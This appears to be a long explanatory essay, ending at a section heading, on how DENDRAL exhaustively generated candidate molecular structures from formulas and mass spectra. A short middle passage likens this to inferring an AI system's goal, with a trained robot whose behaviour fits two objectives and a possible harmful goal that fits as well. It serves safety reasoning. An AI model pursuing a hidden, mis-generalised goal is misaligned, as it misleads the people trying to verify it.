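# Exhaustive hypothesis generation in DENDRAL and what it would take to do the same for the goals of AI systems

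## The problem DENDRAL was built to solve

DENDRAL was a family of computer programs, developed at Stanford University from 1964-65 onwards, that identified unknown organic molecules from laboratory measurements. The programs listed every structure that the known facts about a molecule allowed, each exactly once, and then ranked them by how well they fit the measurements. The name is short for "dendritic algorithm", from the Greek word for tree. Its main figures were the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan, and the chemist Carl Djerassi. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes the project as the first major application of heuristic programming (programming with rules of thumb) to the analysis of experiments in an empirical science.

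Evidence can fit several explanations, and an investigator may have thought of only some of them. DENDRAL addressed this problem in chemistry, and the same problem arises when people try to infer an AI system's objective from its behavior.

### Atoms, formulas and isomers

A molecule is a group of atoms held together by chemical bonds. Each kind of atom has a valence, the number of bonds it forms. Hydrogen forms one, oxygen two, nitrogen usually three and carbon four. Valence rules out most of the arrangements one could draw. For example, the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a water molecule must connect as H–O–H, because H–H–O would need a hydrogen atom with two bonds and an oxygen atom with only one.

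The empirical formula gives the number of atoms of each element, so water is H₂O. (Most chemists now call this the molecular formula.) For larger molecules the formula no longer settles how the atoms connect. Take C₂H₆O, with two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen. The valences add up to sixteen, which makes eight bonds, and eight is the smallest number that can hold nine atoms together. No bond is left over for a ring or a double bond. The oxygen atom has two bonds to place, and there are two ways to place them:

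- Oxygen sits between the two carbons, and each carbon carries three hydrogens: CH₃–O–CH₃. This is dimethyl ether.
- Oxygen bonds to one carbon and one hydrogen. The carbons then have to bond to each other, and the remaining five hydrogens fill the free places: CH₃–CH₂–OH. This is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks.

Oxygen cannot bond to two hydrogens, because that would make a separate water molecule. The list is therefore complete, and anyone can check this. Molecules like these two, with the same formula but different connections between their atoms, are called isomers.

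A drawing of this kind, with atoms as points (nodes) and bonds as lines (edges), is called a molecular graph. It leaves out bond lengths, bond angles and the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Most of DENDRAL's programs treated molecules that differed only in their spatial arrangement as the same. Lindsay and colleagues attribute this choice to the project's source of data, an instrument that is largely insensitive to such differences.

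A chemist can list the isomers of C₂H₆O mentally, but slightly larger molecules soon have too many. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg give counts for ring-free molecules in *On Generality and Problem Solving*. Four carbons with the maximum number of hydrogens form two isomers: butane, with its carbons in a row, and methylpropane, with three in a row and the fourth attached to the middle one. Ten carbons form 75 isomers, and adding one oxygen atom raises the count to 989. Eight carbons with one oxygen and one nitrogen form 2,727.

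### What a mass spectrometer records

Atoms are too small to see with light, so chemists infer their arrangement from indirect measurements, a task called structure elucidation. DENDRAL's main source of evidence was mass spectrometry. The instrument vaporises a sample, often less than a milligram, and bombards the molecules with electrons. Some molecules lose an electron and stay whole, and many break into pieces. An electric field accelerates the resulting ions into a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light ions more than those of heavy ones. A detector then measures how many ions arrive at each mass, producing a mass spectrum, which is a list of masses and their abundances. The heaviest substantial peak usually comes from the unbroken molecule.

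Lindsay and colleagues work through a spectrum with its main peaks at masses 12, 26, 31, 50, 69, 76 and 95. If 95 is the whole molecule, then 76 is what remains after it loses a fluorine atom (19), and 69 is what remains after it loses a carbon (12) and a nitrogen (14) together. The peaks at 31, 50 and 69 match a carbon atom with one, two and three fluorines. These pieces suggest CF₃–CN, trifluoroacetonitrile. Lindsay and colleagues call this a good guess, since the compound is known to be stable, but concede that it may not be the only logical possibility. Valence also permits F₂C=C=N–F, for example. That structure fits the spectrum worse, because it explains the peak at 69 only if a fluorine atom moves during the breakup, but a chemist has to think of it before ruling it out.

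A high-resolution mass spectrometer rules out many possible formulas. Carbon monoxide, a pair of nitrogen atoms and the group C₂H₄ all have a mass of about 28, but the spectrometer can separate them because their exact masses are 27.9949, 28.0062 and 28.0312. Exact mass doesn't show how the atoms are connected, though. Lederberg (1990), in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, gives the example of ethanol and dimethyl ether, which are both C₂H₆O and have a mass of 46.041866, and notes that the difference between them is medically significant.

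The fragments provide the missing information. If one bond in the chain of dimethyl ether breaks, the pieces have masses of 15 and 31. Ethanol can produce the same masses, but it can also break between carbon and oxygen, into pieces of 29 and 17. Real spectra are messier because hydrogen atoms migrate between fragments, some fragments join to others they weren't connected to in the original molecule, and impurities add peaks. Chemists therefore had no routine procedure for working out a structure from a spectrum and relied on expert judgement.

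### Origins at Stanford

DENDRAL grew out of the search for life on Mars. Lederberg had come to Stanford in 1959 to found a genetics department, and in 1960 NASA asked him to set up an instrumentation laboratory there. The laboratory worked on ways to detect life on Mars, and mass spectrometry soon became the favoured method of chemical analysis. It was extremely sensitive and, as Lederberg stresses, did not require guessing in advance which molecules would be found. An instrument on Mars would be far from any chemist, which was another reason to automate the interpretation of its spectra.

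In 1963 and 1964 Lederberg looked for a way to write molecules as graphs that a computer could handle. He developed an algorithm that generates every ring-free molecular graph for a given set of atoms, but he had no clear idea yet how to turn it into a program that reasoned about spectra. Feigenbaum, who moved to Stanford in January 1965, wanted to model how scientists infer hypotheses from data and was looking for a concrete scientific task to do it on. When Lederberg described the algorithm to him, Feigenbaum thought at once of chess programs, in which one component lists the legal moves and another chooses among them.

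A Stanford memo of April 1965 announced the joint project to graduate students as a study of "induction by machine". Georgia Sutherland turned the algorithm into a working program, and her first report on it appeared in February 1967. Buchanan, who had a philosopher's interest in scientific discovery, joined during this period and later rewrote the program's chemical knowledge as a table of explicit rules. Djerassi and his group supplied much of that knowledge. Djerassi was an accomplished mass spectrometrist who, by Lederberg's account, knew nothing about computers when the two began working together.

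### Why chemists wanted a complete list

Chemists could already identify a compound quickly by comparing its spectrum with a library of recorded ones. That works only for compounds in the library, and Lindsay and colleagues put the number of newly discovered compounds at about 100,000 a year. Researchers need to know a compound's structure before they can assess whether it is toxic or useful as a drug, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*.

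Djerassi gives the deeper reason in his foreword to the 1980 book: a structural chemist must be able to claim to have considered "every possible structure compatible with the available chemical and physical evidence". He contrasts this with synthetic chemistry, where one working route to a molecule is enough and nobody expects the chemist to claim to have thought of them all.

If a chemist shows that a route produces a molecule, the existence of other routes doesn't make that claim false. But identifying a molecule as ethanol means ruling out the alternatives, and one overlooked structure that fits the data equally well is enough to undermine the identification. A chemist who tests five candidates and finds one that fits has learned only that it fits better than the other four. Lederberg therefore called the task "exhaustive elimination", with the aim of finding all the solutions that match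 the spectrum.

### Generating, testing and planning

Lindsay and colleagues describe DENDRAL's generator, the program that lists candidate structures, as exhaustive and nonredundant, meaning that it omits no member of a stated set and lists none twice. The set is every molecular graph that the given atoms can form within the rules of valence. A program could easily list the same molecule twice, because CH₃–CH₂–OH and HO–CH₂–CH₃ are one molecule read from opposite ends. Lederberg's algorithm prevents this by allowing each molecule only one standard written form. The first versions covered ring-free molecules, and later ones added rings.

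The tester uses a theory of how molecules break apart in the mass spectrometer to predict the spectrum each candidate would produce. It then compares the prediction with the measured spectrum, rejects candidates that fit badly and ranks the others. This design separates the method for generating structures from the knowledge of mass spectrometry used to test them.

The strategy known as generate and test needs only a generator and a tester. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, dismissed it as too inefficient for any serious problem. Lederberg answered that Minsky had chess in mind, with some 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, whereas many scientific problems have between a million and a trillion candidates, few enough for a computer to handle. That was a fair reply about the number of candidates, but it did not address how long each test takes. Feigenbaum and colleagues report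 that plain generate and test broke down in DENDRAL because the generator produced too many candidates and the tester took too long over each one.

Their remedy was a planner that runs before the generator. It searches the spectrum for patterns that chemists associate with particular groups of atoms, and uses them to list the substructures each candidate must contain and those it must not. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum show the effect in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL* with 3-octanone, a ring-free compound with the formula C₈H₁₆O. That formula has 698 chemically stable ring-free isomers, but with the planner's constraints the generator produced only three, including the correct structure. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that for organic amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, specialised methods of this sort ran up to thirty thousand times faster than the program's most general ones.

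Plain generate and test builds each candidate in full before consulting the spectrum, whereas plan, generate and test uses the spectrum to narrow the set before building anything. Lederberg gives what he calls a stupidly trivial example: if the sample contains no nitrogen, it is wasteful to generate all the molecules with nitrogen and then strike them out one at a time. Planning works only if the planner's conclusions take a form that the generator can use, and in DENDRAL all the components worked with molecular graphs. With planning, the generator produces every structure consistent with the plan, and only those, so a mistaken constraint can remove the right molecule before any test.

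### The same question about goals

Engineers produce many AI systems by training, which means adjusting the system automatically until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing its rules by hand. Suppose a warehouse robot trained this way carries every parcel to a green door, which was always the nearest door in the training warehouse. An observer could describe the robot's objective as reaching the green door or as reaching the nearest door. Both descriptions fit everything the robot has done so far, much as ethanol and dimethyl ether both fit a mass of 46. The two descriptions imply different behaviour only in a building where some other door is closer.

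A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action in each situation. A reward function represents an objective by assigning a number to each situation or action, with a higher total meaning more success. A goal hypothesis is a proposed statement of the objective that a system's behaviour serves, expressed as a reward function or in ordinary words. Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

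Anyone who wants to certify that a system's goal is harmless faces the same problem as Djerassi's structural chemist. Even if a harmless goal fits the system's behaviour, a harmful one that nobody has thought of may fit equally well. The question is whether a program could list every goal hypothesis compatible with the evidence, as DENDRAL listed molecules. Graph notation and the rules of valence defined the candidate molecules before anyone looked at a spectrum, but it is far from obvious what would define the candidate goals.

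Lindsay and colleagues call the uniform notation for hypotheses both a basic feature of DENDRAL and an important limitation on where its methods apply. This limitation affected a companion system, Meta-DENDRAL, which used the spectra of molecules with known structures to try to infer general rules about how molecules break apart. It followed the same sequence of planning, generating and testing, but its generator was not exhaustive and could produce duplicates, because the set of all possible rules was not well defined.

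## How the generator lists every molecule exactly once

The possible molecules form a well-defined set, unlike Meta-DENDRAL's rules. A finite collection of atoms can connect in only finitely many ways, so a complete list exists. The difficulty is producing that list without missing or repeating a structure.

Lindsay and colleagues relate the generator to an old model of scientific discovery, induction by enumeration, in which the investigator goes through every possible hypothesis. Philosophers and scientists gave up the model because listing every hypothesis seemed impossible. DENDRAL revived it for one kind of hypothesis, the structure of an organic molecule.

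In *DENDRAL-64*, a December 1964 report to NASA, Lederberg found existing chemical notations poorly suited to producing a complete list of isomers. He started instead from a 1931 paper in which Henry Henze and Charles Blair worked out how many hydrocarbons (molecules of only carbon and hydrogen) there are of each size. Lederberg adapted their counting method to write down each molecule.

### One molecule, many descriptions

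Lederberg called writing out every possible description of a set of atoms "an elementary but tedious exercise in permutations". Recognising when two descriptions refer to the same molecule is harder. Buchanan and colleagues give ten correct ways to write one small molecule, in which a carbon atom has single bonds to an NH₂ group and an O–CH₃ group and a double bond to a sulfur atom.

DENDRAL's notation writes a molecule on one line. A dot stands for a single bond and a colon for a double bond. The notation leaves out hydrogen atoms because valence determines where they go. The bond signs after an atom show how many branches follow it. In `C.:.NSO.C`, the first carbon has a single, a double and a single bond, so the three branches `N`, `S` and `O.C` follow it. The string `O..CC.:NS` describes the same molecule starting from the oxygen. The notation needs no brackets because the number of bond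 signs after each atom determines where each branch ends.

Of the ten strings, DENDRAL's rules allow only `C.:.NSO.C`, which is the canonical form. If every molecule has one canonical form, a program can tell whether two molecules are the same by comparing their canonical strings. Lederberg had two uses for such a form. One was to convert a chemist's description of a known molecule into the standard one. The other was to generate a dictionary of all possible molecules by writing only canonical strings, in order. Both uses require a fixed starting place in the molecule and a fixed order for listing the branches.

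### Finding the centre of a tree

A ring-free molecule is a tree in the mathematical sense: cutting any bond separates it into two pieces. Every tree has a unique central point, its centroid, as the French mathematician Camille Jordan proved in 1869. Counting only the atoms other than hydrogen, the rule is as follows:

- If some atom has only branches that each contain less than half of all the atoms, that atom is the centroid.
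- If no atom meets this condition, the centroid is a bond with exactly half of the atoms on each side. This happens only when the number of atoms is even.

A centroid always exists, and a search from any atom will find it. At each step, if a branch contains more than half of the molecule's atoms, the search moves to the first atom of that branch. The part left behind contains less than half, so the search never moves back, and it must stop because the molecule is finite. It stops at an atom with no branch above half. If all of that atom's branches are below half, the atom is the centroid. If one branch contains exactly half, the centroid is the bond leading to it.

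There can't be two centroids either. Suppose that every branch of atom P and every branch of atom Q held less than half of the molecule. The branch of P that contains Q and the branch of Q that contains P would together cover the whole molecule, which is impossible if each holds less than half. If a bond divides the molecule into equal halves, every atom has the half on the other side of the bond within one of its branches, so no atom qualifies. Any other bond lies inside one of the halves and cuts off a piece smaller than half, so no other bond qualifies.

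Ethanol can be read as CH₃–CH₂–OH or HO–CH₂–CH₃, and the centroid removes this ambiguity. Ethanol has three non-hydrogen atoms, and the middle carbon is the centroid in both readings, so the canonical form is `C..CO`. Dimethyl ether has oxygen at its centre, so its canonical form is `O..CC`.

Lederberg works through a larger case, the amino acid methionine, CH₃–S–CH₂–CH₂–CH(NH₂)–COOH. It has nine atoms besides hydrogen. The carbon attached to the nitrogen has branches of one, three and four atoms. Each branch contains fewer than half of the nine atoms, so this carbon is the centroid. The canonical form is `C...NC.:OOC.C.S.C`. The string `C..S.CC.C..NC.:OO` also describes methionine, but it starts at the CH₂ next to the sulfur. That carbon has a branch of six atoms, so the rules exclude the string.

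### Putting the branches in order

Even with the centre fixed, ethanol could be written as `C..CO` or `C..OC`, depending on which branch comes first. DENDRAL therefore ranks all possible branches and requires the branches on each atom to appear in ascending order.

Lederberg likens ranking two branches to comparing two whole numbers, starting with the most significant digit and stopping at the first difference. The ranking first compares the number of atoms in each branch. If the numbers are equal, it compares composition, with carbon ranking lowest, followed by nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur. Next it compares the number of extra bonds, counting a double bond as one and a triple bond as two. If the branches still tie, it compares the first atom of each by how many smaller branches it carries, which element it is and what kind of bond leads into it. It then compares the smaller branches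 in the same way until it finds a difference or runs out of atoms, in which case the two branches are identical.

The ranking also applies to whole molecules. Citric acid and isocitric acid have the same formula, with thirteen non-hydrogen atoms. Leaving out hydrogen, the central carbon has four branches in citric acid, of one, three, four and four atoms, and three branches in isocitric acid, of three, four and five atoms. That difference alone puts isocitric acid earlier in the list.

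The details of the ranking are largely arbitrary. Putting oxygen below nitrogen would have worked just as well, as long as the program used the same rule throughout. The centroid, by contrast, depends only on the molecule's structure.

### The five hexanes

For example, the program uses these rules to generate the structures of hexane, C₆H₁₄. It starts with six unbonded carbon atoms and considers every kind of centre the molecule could have.

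If the centre is a bond, each side has three carbons. They can lie in a row, `C.C.C`, or the first carbon can carry the other two, `C..CC`. Swapping the two sides of a single bond gives the same molecule, so the order of the branches doesn't matter. Both branches can be straight, both can be forked, or there can be one of each, which makes three molecules.

If the centre is an atom, five carbons remain for its branches, and each branch can hold at most two. Two branches could hold only four carbons, so the central atom needs at least three branches. Three branches must have sizes 1, 2 and 2. Four branches, the most that carbon's valence allows, must have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 2. A branch of one or two carbons has only one form, so each set of sizes gives one molecule.

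| Centre | Branch sizes | Canonical form | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 3, 3 | `.C.C.CC.C.C` | hexane |
| Bond | 3, 3 | `.C.C.CC..CC` | 2-methylpentane |
| Bond | 3, 3 | `.C..CCC..CC` | 2,3-dimethylbutane |
| Atom | 1, 2, 2 | `C...CC.CC.C` | 3-methylpentane |
| Atom | 1, 1, 1, 2 | `C....CCCC.C` | 2,2-dimethylbutane |

The dot at the start of the top three strings stands for the central bond, which has a branch on either side. These five are all the molecules with the formula C₆H₁₄.

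A program that treated the two sides of the central bond as different would count straight–forked and forked–straight separately and list 2-methylpentane twice. In general, if a branch of a given size has r possible forms, the number of ways to choose m such branches, ignoring order and allowing repeats, is the binomial coefficient "r + m − 1 choose m". For hexane's central bond, r and m are both 2, so the number is "3 choose 2", which is 3.

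### Building branches from smaller branches

The program generates larger branches with nearly the same procedure it uses for a whole molecule. A branch needs no centroid because it already has a fixed starting point, the bond that attaches it to the rest of the molecule. The program chooses the branch's first atom, divides the remaining atoms among smaller branches in every possible way, and then builds each of those. The procedure is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to smaller and smaller branches, and it stops at single atoms.

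Take a branch of five carbons. Its first carbon has one bond to the rest of the molecule and can carry up to three smaller branches, which share the other four carbons:

- One smaller branch of four carbons has four possible forms.
- Smaller branches of one and three carbons give two forms, because a three-carbon branch has two.
- Two smaller branches of two carbons give one form.
- Smaller branches of one, one and two carbons give one form.

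That makes eight forms, the same eight that Lindsay and colleagues list with their diagrams and canonical strings. Branches of one to five carbons have 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 forms, respectively.

These few numbers are enough to reproduce the count of 75 isomers that Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg reported for ten carbons with the maximum number of hydrogens. Each molecule has either a central bond, with five carbons on each side, or a central atom, whose branches share the other nine carbons with at most four in each.

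| Centre | Branch sizes | Number of molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | 5, 5 | 36 |
| Atom | 1, 4, 4 | 10 |
| Atom | 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| Atom | 3, 3, 3 | 4 |
| Atom | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 8 |
| Atom | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 4 |
| Atom | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Atom | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

In the top row, for example, the number of unordered pairs from eight forms, counting pairs of the same form, is 9 choose 2, or 36. The rows add up to 75.

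When a formula contains other elements, the program also has to choose which element goes at the centre and which atoms go into each branch. For C₂H₆O, the centroid must be an atom with two one-atom branches. Putting carbon at the centre leaves a carbon and an oxygen for the branches, which gives ethanol, while putting oxygen there leaves two carbons, which gives dimethyl ether. The program treats double and triple bonds similarly. It calculates from the formula how many extra bonds the molecule has and distributes them over the possible places.

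Buchanan and colleagues' program begins with the lowest-ranking structure for a formula and rearranges its atoms and extra bonds to make the next one up, until it reaches the highest. Each structure ranks higher than the one before, so the program never has to search its earlier output for duplicates. It can also keep a dictionary of branches it has already built, which saves time when the same small group of atoms comes up again.

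### Why the list is complete and has no duplicates

The list includes every ring-free molecule that the atoms and their valences allow. Each such molecule has a centroid, which is either an atom or a bond, and the program tries every possible one. For each centroid, it tries every way of dividing the remaining atoms into branches. Each branch is smaller than the molecule, so the same reasoning applies to its first atom and its smaller branches, down to single atoms.

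If two entries in the list described the same molecule, both would start from its only centroid and have the same branches. The ranking allows only one order for those branches, and the same reasoning applies inside each branch. The two strings would therefore be identical, but the program writes each string only once, so no molecule is listed twice.

Without the centroid, the list would be complete but contain many duplicates. If the program could start from any atom, the five hexanes would have 18 descriptions in total, even with the branches in order. Hexane would appear three times, because a description of its six-carbon chain could start from the end, the next carbon in, or the middle. If the program skipped a way of dividing the atoms among branches, it would miss molecules. For example, without the division into branches of 1, 1, 1 and 2 carbons, it would never produce 2,2-dimethylbutane.

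### Why rings need a different method

Many organic molecules contain rings, and the centroid doesn't work for them. Cutting one bond of a ring leaves the atoms connected, so a ring has no separate branches to compare. In a ring of six identical atoms, no atom is a better starting point than any other.

In 1964 Lederberg thought he had solved most of the problems of describing rings, but he called programming a generator for them "a formidable task" and advised postponing it. The early program could handle a ring only if the user supplied it as a superatom, a group of atoms that the generator treats as one atom and expands later. The user also had to list the ring's symmetries. For a six-membered carbon ring, Buchanan and colleagues enter eleven rotations and reflections, not counting the one that leaves the ring unchanged. They call the handling of rings the program's major deficiency.

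In the early 1970s, the mathematician Harold Brown, with Larry Masinter and Larry Hjelmeland, helped remove this limitation by making it possible for the program to construct the superatoms itself. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference. XII* (Masinter, 1973) presented the exhaustive generation of isomers with and without rings.

The full generator begins by separating the ring systems from everything else. A ring superatom consists of one or more connected rings, contains only ring atoms, and has free valences where other atoms can attach. Treating each superatom as a single atom makes the molecule a tree, so the program can apply Lederberg's method. The generator therefore builds all possible ring superatoms, connects them with the remaining atoms into trees, and then replaces each superatom with its full structure.

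### Dividing the atoms of C₁₀H₁₉N

In their book, Lindsay and colleagues explain the method with the formula C₁₀H₁₉N. Ten carbons and one nitrogen can hold up to 23 hydrogens in a molecule with only single bonds and no rings. This formula has 19, so it is missing two pairs. Each ring removes one pair of hydrogens, because closing it uses one free place on each of two atoms, and each double bond removes one pair for the same reason. The formula therefore has two degrees of unsaturation, which Lindsay and colleagues write as U₂.

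For simplicity, the generator treats a double bond as a ring of two atoms and a triple bond as two rings. Counted this way, every molecule with the formula C₁₀H₁₉N has exactly two rings, which may be joined in one superatom or form two separate ones.

The program then divides the atoms in every possible way between the ring superatoms and a remainder. Each superatom needs at least two atoms and one degree of unsaturation. Hydrogen forms only one bond, so it cannot be in a ring and always goes in the remainder. These rules allow 71 divisions, 19 with a single two-ring superatom and 52 with two one-ring superatoms.

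One of the 71 puts nine carbons and the nitrogen into a two-ring superatom and leaves one carbon over. The next step is to work out how many free valences this superatom has. Connecting K atoms into a tree takes K − 1 bonds, and each of the U rings adds one more. Every bond uses two valences, one at either end. If S is the sum of the atoms' valences, the number of free valences is

F = S − 2(K − 1 + U) = S − 2K + 2 − 2U.

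Nine carbons and a nitrogen have S = 9 × 4 + 3 = 39. With K = 10 and U = 2, this gives 39 − 20 + 2 − 4 = 17 free valences.

### Vertex graphs

The generator distributes the 17 free valences among the atoms of the ring system. An atom needs at least two of its valences to stay in a ring, so a carbon can have at most two free ones and the nitrogen at most one. This leaves three possible distributions, each of which determines how many bonds every atom has within the ring system.

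| Free valences on nitrogen | Free valences on the nine carbons | Atoms with 2, 3 and 4 ring bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | eight carbons with 2, one with 1 | 8, 2, 0 |
| 1 | seven carbons with 2, two with 1 | 8, 2, 0 |
| 1 | eight carbons with 2, one with 0 | 9, 0, 1 |

Atoms with two ring bonds make a ring longer but don't affect how the rings connect. The program therefore removes these atoms and closes each gap with a line. The result is a vertex graph, which shows how the rings connect but not how large they are.

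In the top two rows, two atoms with three ring bonds each remain. Their vertex graph has two points joined by three lines, which Lindsay and colleagues call a hosohedron. In the bottom row, one atom with four ring bonds remains, and its vertex graph is a single point with two loops. This represents two rings that share only one atom, which chemists call spiro-fused.

For more complicated ring systems, the program looks up the vertex graph in a stored catalogue. By 1980 the catalogue contained several thousand graphs, including every graph with up to 18 points in which each point has three lines, and some that also have points with four lines. The programmers handled points with more than four lines indirectly, for example by representing a point with six lines as two connected points with four lines each.

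### Placing atoms without repeating a structure

To turn a vertex graph back into a ring system, the program puts back the atoms it removed in three rounds of labelling. It decides how many atoms go on each line of the vertex graph, then how many free valences each atom has, and finally which element each atom is. All three rounds are versions of the same mathematical problem, which is to assign labels to the parts of a graph in every distinct way. Symmetry makes this difficult because two assignments that look different may be the same once the graph is rotated or reflected.

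In the C₁₀H₁₉N example, the generator has to place eight atoms on the hosohedron's three lines. If the lines were distinguishable, it could do this in 45 ways ("10 choose 2"), but all three join the same two points, so they are interchangeable. Placing 5, 2 and 1 atoms on them gives the same skeleton as placing 1, 5 and 2.

Dividing 45 by the six possible orders of three lines gives 7.5, which cannot be right. The division fails because some placements have fewer than six different orders. For example, 4, 4 and 0 has only three. Burnside's lemma, a standard result in the mathematics of symmetry, corrects for this. The number of distinct placements equals the average number that each symmetry leaves unchanged, with the average taken over all the symmetries:

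- Leaving the lines where they are changes none of the 45 placements.
- Swapping two lines leaves a placement unchanged if both lines hold the same number of atoms. That number can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives five placements. There are three pairs of lines to swap, so the total is 15.
- Rotating all three lines leaves a placement unchanged only if all three hold the same number. Eight isn't divisible by three, so both rotations contribute 0.

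The result is (45 + 15 + 0)/6 = 10. Swapping the two end points moves no atom from one line to another, so it doesn't affect this count.

Lindsay and colleagues list the ten placements, each of which corresponds to a ring system. The placement (4, 0, 4) gives two six-membered rings that share a side, since each ring consists of four atoms from one line and the two end points. The placement (7, 0, 1) gives a nine-membered ring and a three-membered ring that share a side. In (8, 0, 0), two of the lines are empty, so two direct bonds connect the end points, which gives a ten-membered ring with one double bond.

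Each placement also leaves fewer symmetries for the next round. The bare hosohedron has twelve: six orders of the lines, each with or without a swap of the end points. Only four of them preserve the (4, 0, 4) skeleton. The next round places the nitrogen in this skeleton. If the nitrogen has one free valence, it takes one of the eight places outside the shared side. The four symmetries group these places into two sets of four, so there are two distinct choices: directly next to the shared side or one place further along. If the nitrogen has no free valence, it sits at one end of the shared side, and both ends are equivalent. The skeleton therefore gives three ring superatoms.

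In this example, the round that assigns free valences already determines where the nitrogen goes, because nitrogen is the only atom with a valence of three. The final round matters when several elements have the same valence, as oxygen and sulfur do.

### The labelling algorithm

Burnside's lemma gives the number of distinct labellings but doesn't produce them. *Constructive Graph Labeling Using Double Cosets* (Brown, Masinter and Hjelmeland, 1972) presents an algorithm that lists them all. Its example places three nitrogen and seven carbon labels on a graph with ten nodes. The graph has the same four symmetries as two six-membered rings that share a side.

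*Chemical graph generators* (Yirik and Steinbeck, 2021) defines a symmetry of this kind, called an automorphism, as a rearrangement of the nodes that maps the graph onto itself. The example has four symmetries. One is the identity, which moves nothing, two move every node, and one keeps two nodes in place and swaps the other eight in pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three nodes for the nitrogens, and the identity preserves them all. The two symmetries that move every node preserve none, because they swap nodes in pairs and three nodes cannot be divided into pairs. The last symmetry preserves a choice if one nitrogen is on a fixed node and the other two are on a swapped pair, which happens in 2 × 4 = 8 ways. The number of distinct labellings is the average number of choices that a symmetry preserves, (120 + 8)/4 = 32. Brown and colleagues obtain the same figure from a general formula by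 the mathematician George Pólya.

To list the 32 molecules, the generator numbers the ten nodes and the ten labels. Each way of matching labels to nodes is then one of the 3,628,800 permutations of ten objects. Two permutations describe the same molecule if exchanging identical labels and applying symmetries of the graph can turn one into the other. All the permutations that describe the same molecule form a set called a double coset, so the generator must pick exactly one permutation from each of the 32 double cosets.

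A direct search for these representatives would be far too slow. Brown and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive, in both time and memory, even for permutations of ten objects. They made it manageable in several ways:

- The algorithm places one kind of label at a time. It puts the nitrogens on the graph, leaves the other nodes blank, and fills the blanks afterwards. With more than two kinds of label, it repeats the process on the nodes that are still blank.
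- The permutations have a fixed dictionary order, so the algorithm can choose a standard representative from a group of equivalent ones.
- The symmetries show in advance which placements are unnecessary. If some symmetry can carry any node to any other, for instance, the algorithm can always put the first label on node 1, because every other placement is equivalent to one of these.
- For each finished labelling, the algorithm works out which symmetries remain. The next step needs them to recognise duplicates.

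The fixed order serves the same purpose here as the ranking of branches does in ring-free molecules. Any order works, as long as it picks out one description from each set of equivalent descriptions.

### From ring superatoms to whole molecules

Once the program has its ring superatoms, it connects them with the remaining atoms. In the C₁₀H₁₉N example, one carbon is left over. A superatom and a single carbon form only one tree, with a bond between the two. Other divisions may leave several atoms, in which case the program generates all the trees using the method for ring-free molecules.

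The last step replaces the superatom with its actual atoms. A carbon has interchangeable valences, but the free valences of a ring superatom can be in different positions, so the program must decide which ring atom the leftover carbon attaches to. The three superatoms from the (4, 0, 4) skeleton show the effect of symmetry:

- If the nitrogen is next to the shared side, no symmetry remains. All ten ring atoms have at least one free valence, so there are ten distinct places for the extra carbon.
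- If the nitrogen is one place further along, there is again no symmetry, and there are ten more structures.
- If the nitrogen is at an end of the shared side, it has no free valence. The skeleton still has a reflection that exchanges its two rings. Eight of the carbons form four equivalent pairs, and the ninth is at the other end of the shared side, which gives five places.

This skeleton therefore gives 25 isomers of C₁₀H₁₉N. The generator adds the hydrogens last. The extra carbon fills one of the superatom's 17 free valences and adds three of its own, leaving 17 − 1 + 3 = 19 places for hydrogens, as the formula requires. The full list also includes the structures from the other nine skeletons, the spiro-fused rings and the other 70 divisions of the atoms.

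### What was proved and what was tested

The argument for ring-free molecules takes a few paragraphs, but the complete generator is much more complicated. Lindsay and colleagues state that its algorithm has been rigorously proved correct, citing *Constructive graph labeling using double cosets* (Brown, Hjelmeland and Masinter, 1974), the journal version of the 1972 report.

The proofs in the report concern the labelling algorithm, which all three rounds use. Brown and colleagues prove that the method of placing one kind of label at a time produces exactly one representative of every double coset. This is the algebraic form of DENDRAL's guarantee that its list is complete and has no duplicates.

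A companion paper, *An algorithm for the construction of the graphs of organic molecules* (1974), gives a formal proof for building ring systems from the catalogue of vertex graphs. The proof covers structures built from graphs in the catalogue, which, according to the abstract, contains "most" of the graphs needed for the more common organic molecules. The algorithm cannot produce a molecule whose vertex graph is missing, so completeness for ring-containing molecules depends on the catalogue as well as the algorithm.

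A proof about an algorithm also doesn't show that a particular program implements it correctly. William White wrote the first implementation of the ring-free method in 1965, and Sutherland then extended it. The later generator for rings was considerably more complex. A programmer can mistype a condition or end a loop one step too early, and the program may still run normally and print a plausible list. In 1980 Lindsay and colleagues knew of no procedure for proving that a program correctly implements a complex algorithm.

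The developers relied on tests instead. For many formulas, the program produced the same number of isomers that mathematicians or chemists had calculated independently. The developers also compared its output extensively with examples worked out by hand. Lindsay and colleagues "do not seriously doubt" the program's correctness.

Matching totals are good evidence that the list is correct, but an omission and a duplicate can cancel out. If a faulty program left out 2,2-dimethylbutane and listed 2-methylpentane twice, it would still report five hexanes. Checking the structures by hand would reveal the mistake, but this is practical only for formulas with short lists, and chemists wanted the program mainly for those with longer ones.

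The distinction matters because Djerassi wanted structural chemists to be able to claim that their lists of candidates were complete. A chemist eliminates candidates from the list the program prints, so if a programming error leaves out the right structure, the chemist will identify the wrong molecule even though the proof of the algorithm is valid. Chemists can reduce this risk by comparing the list, structure by structure, with the output of a separately written generator, such as the later program MOLGEN. Two programs that use different methods are unlikely to omit the same molecule by accident, although they could share a mistaken assumption about which structures to include.

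## Turning a spectrum into constraints

The formula C₂₀H₄₃N, which allows no rings or double bonds, has 14,715,813 isomers, far too many to test one at a time. DENDRAL's planner uses the spectrum to make two lists for the generator. GOODLIST contains the substructures that every candidate must include, and BADLIST contains those that no candidate may include.

### Finding the mass of the whole molecule

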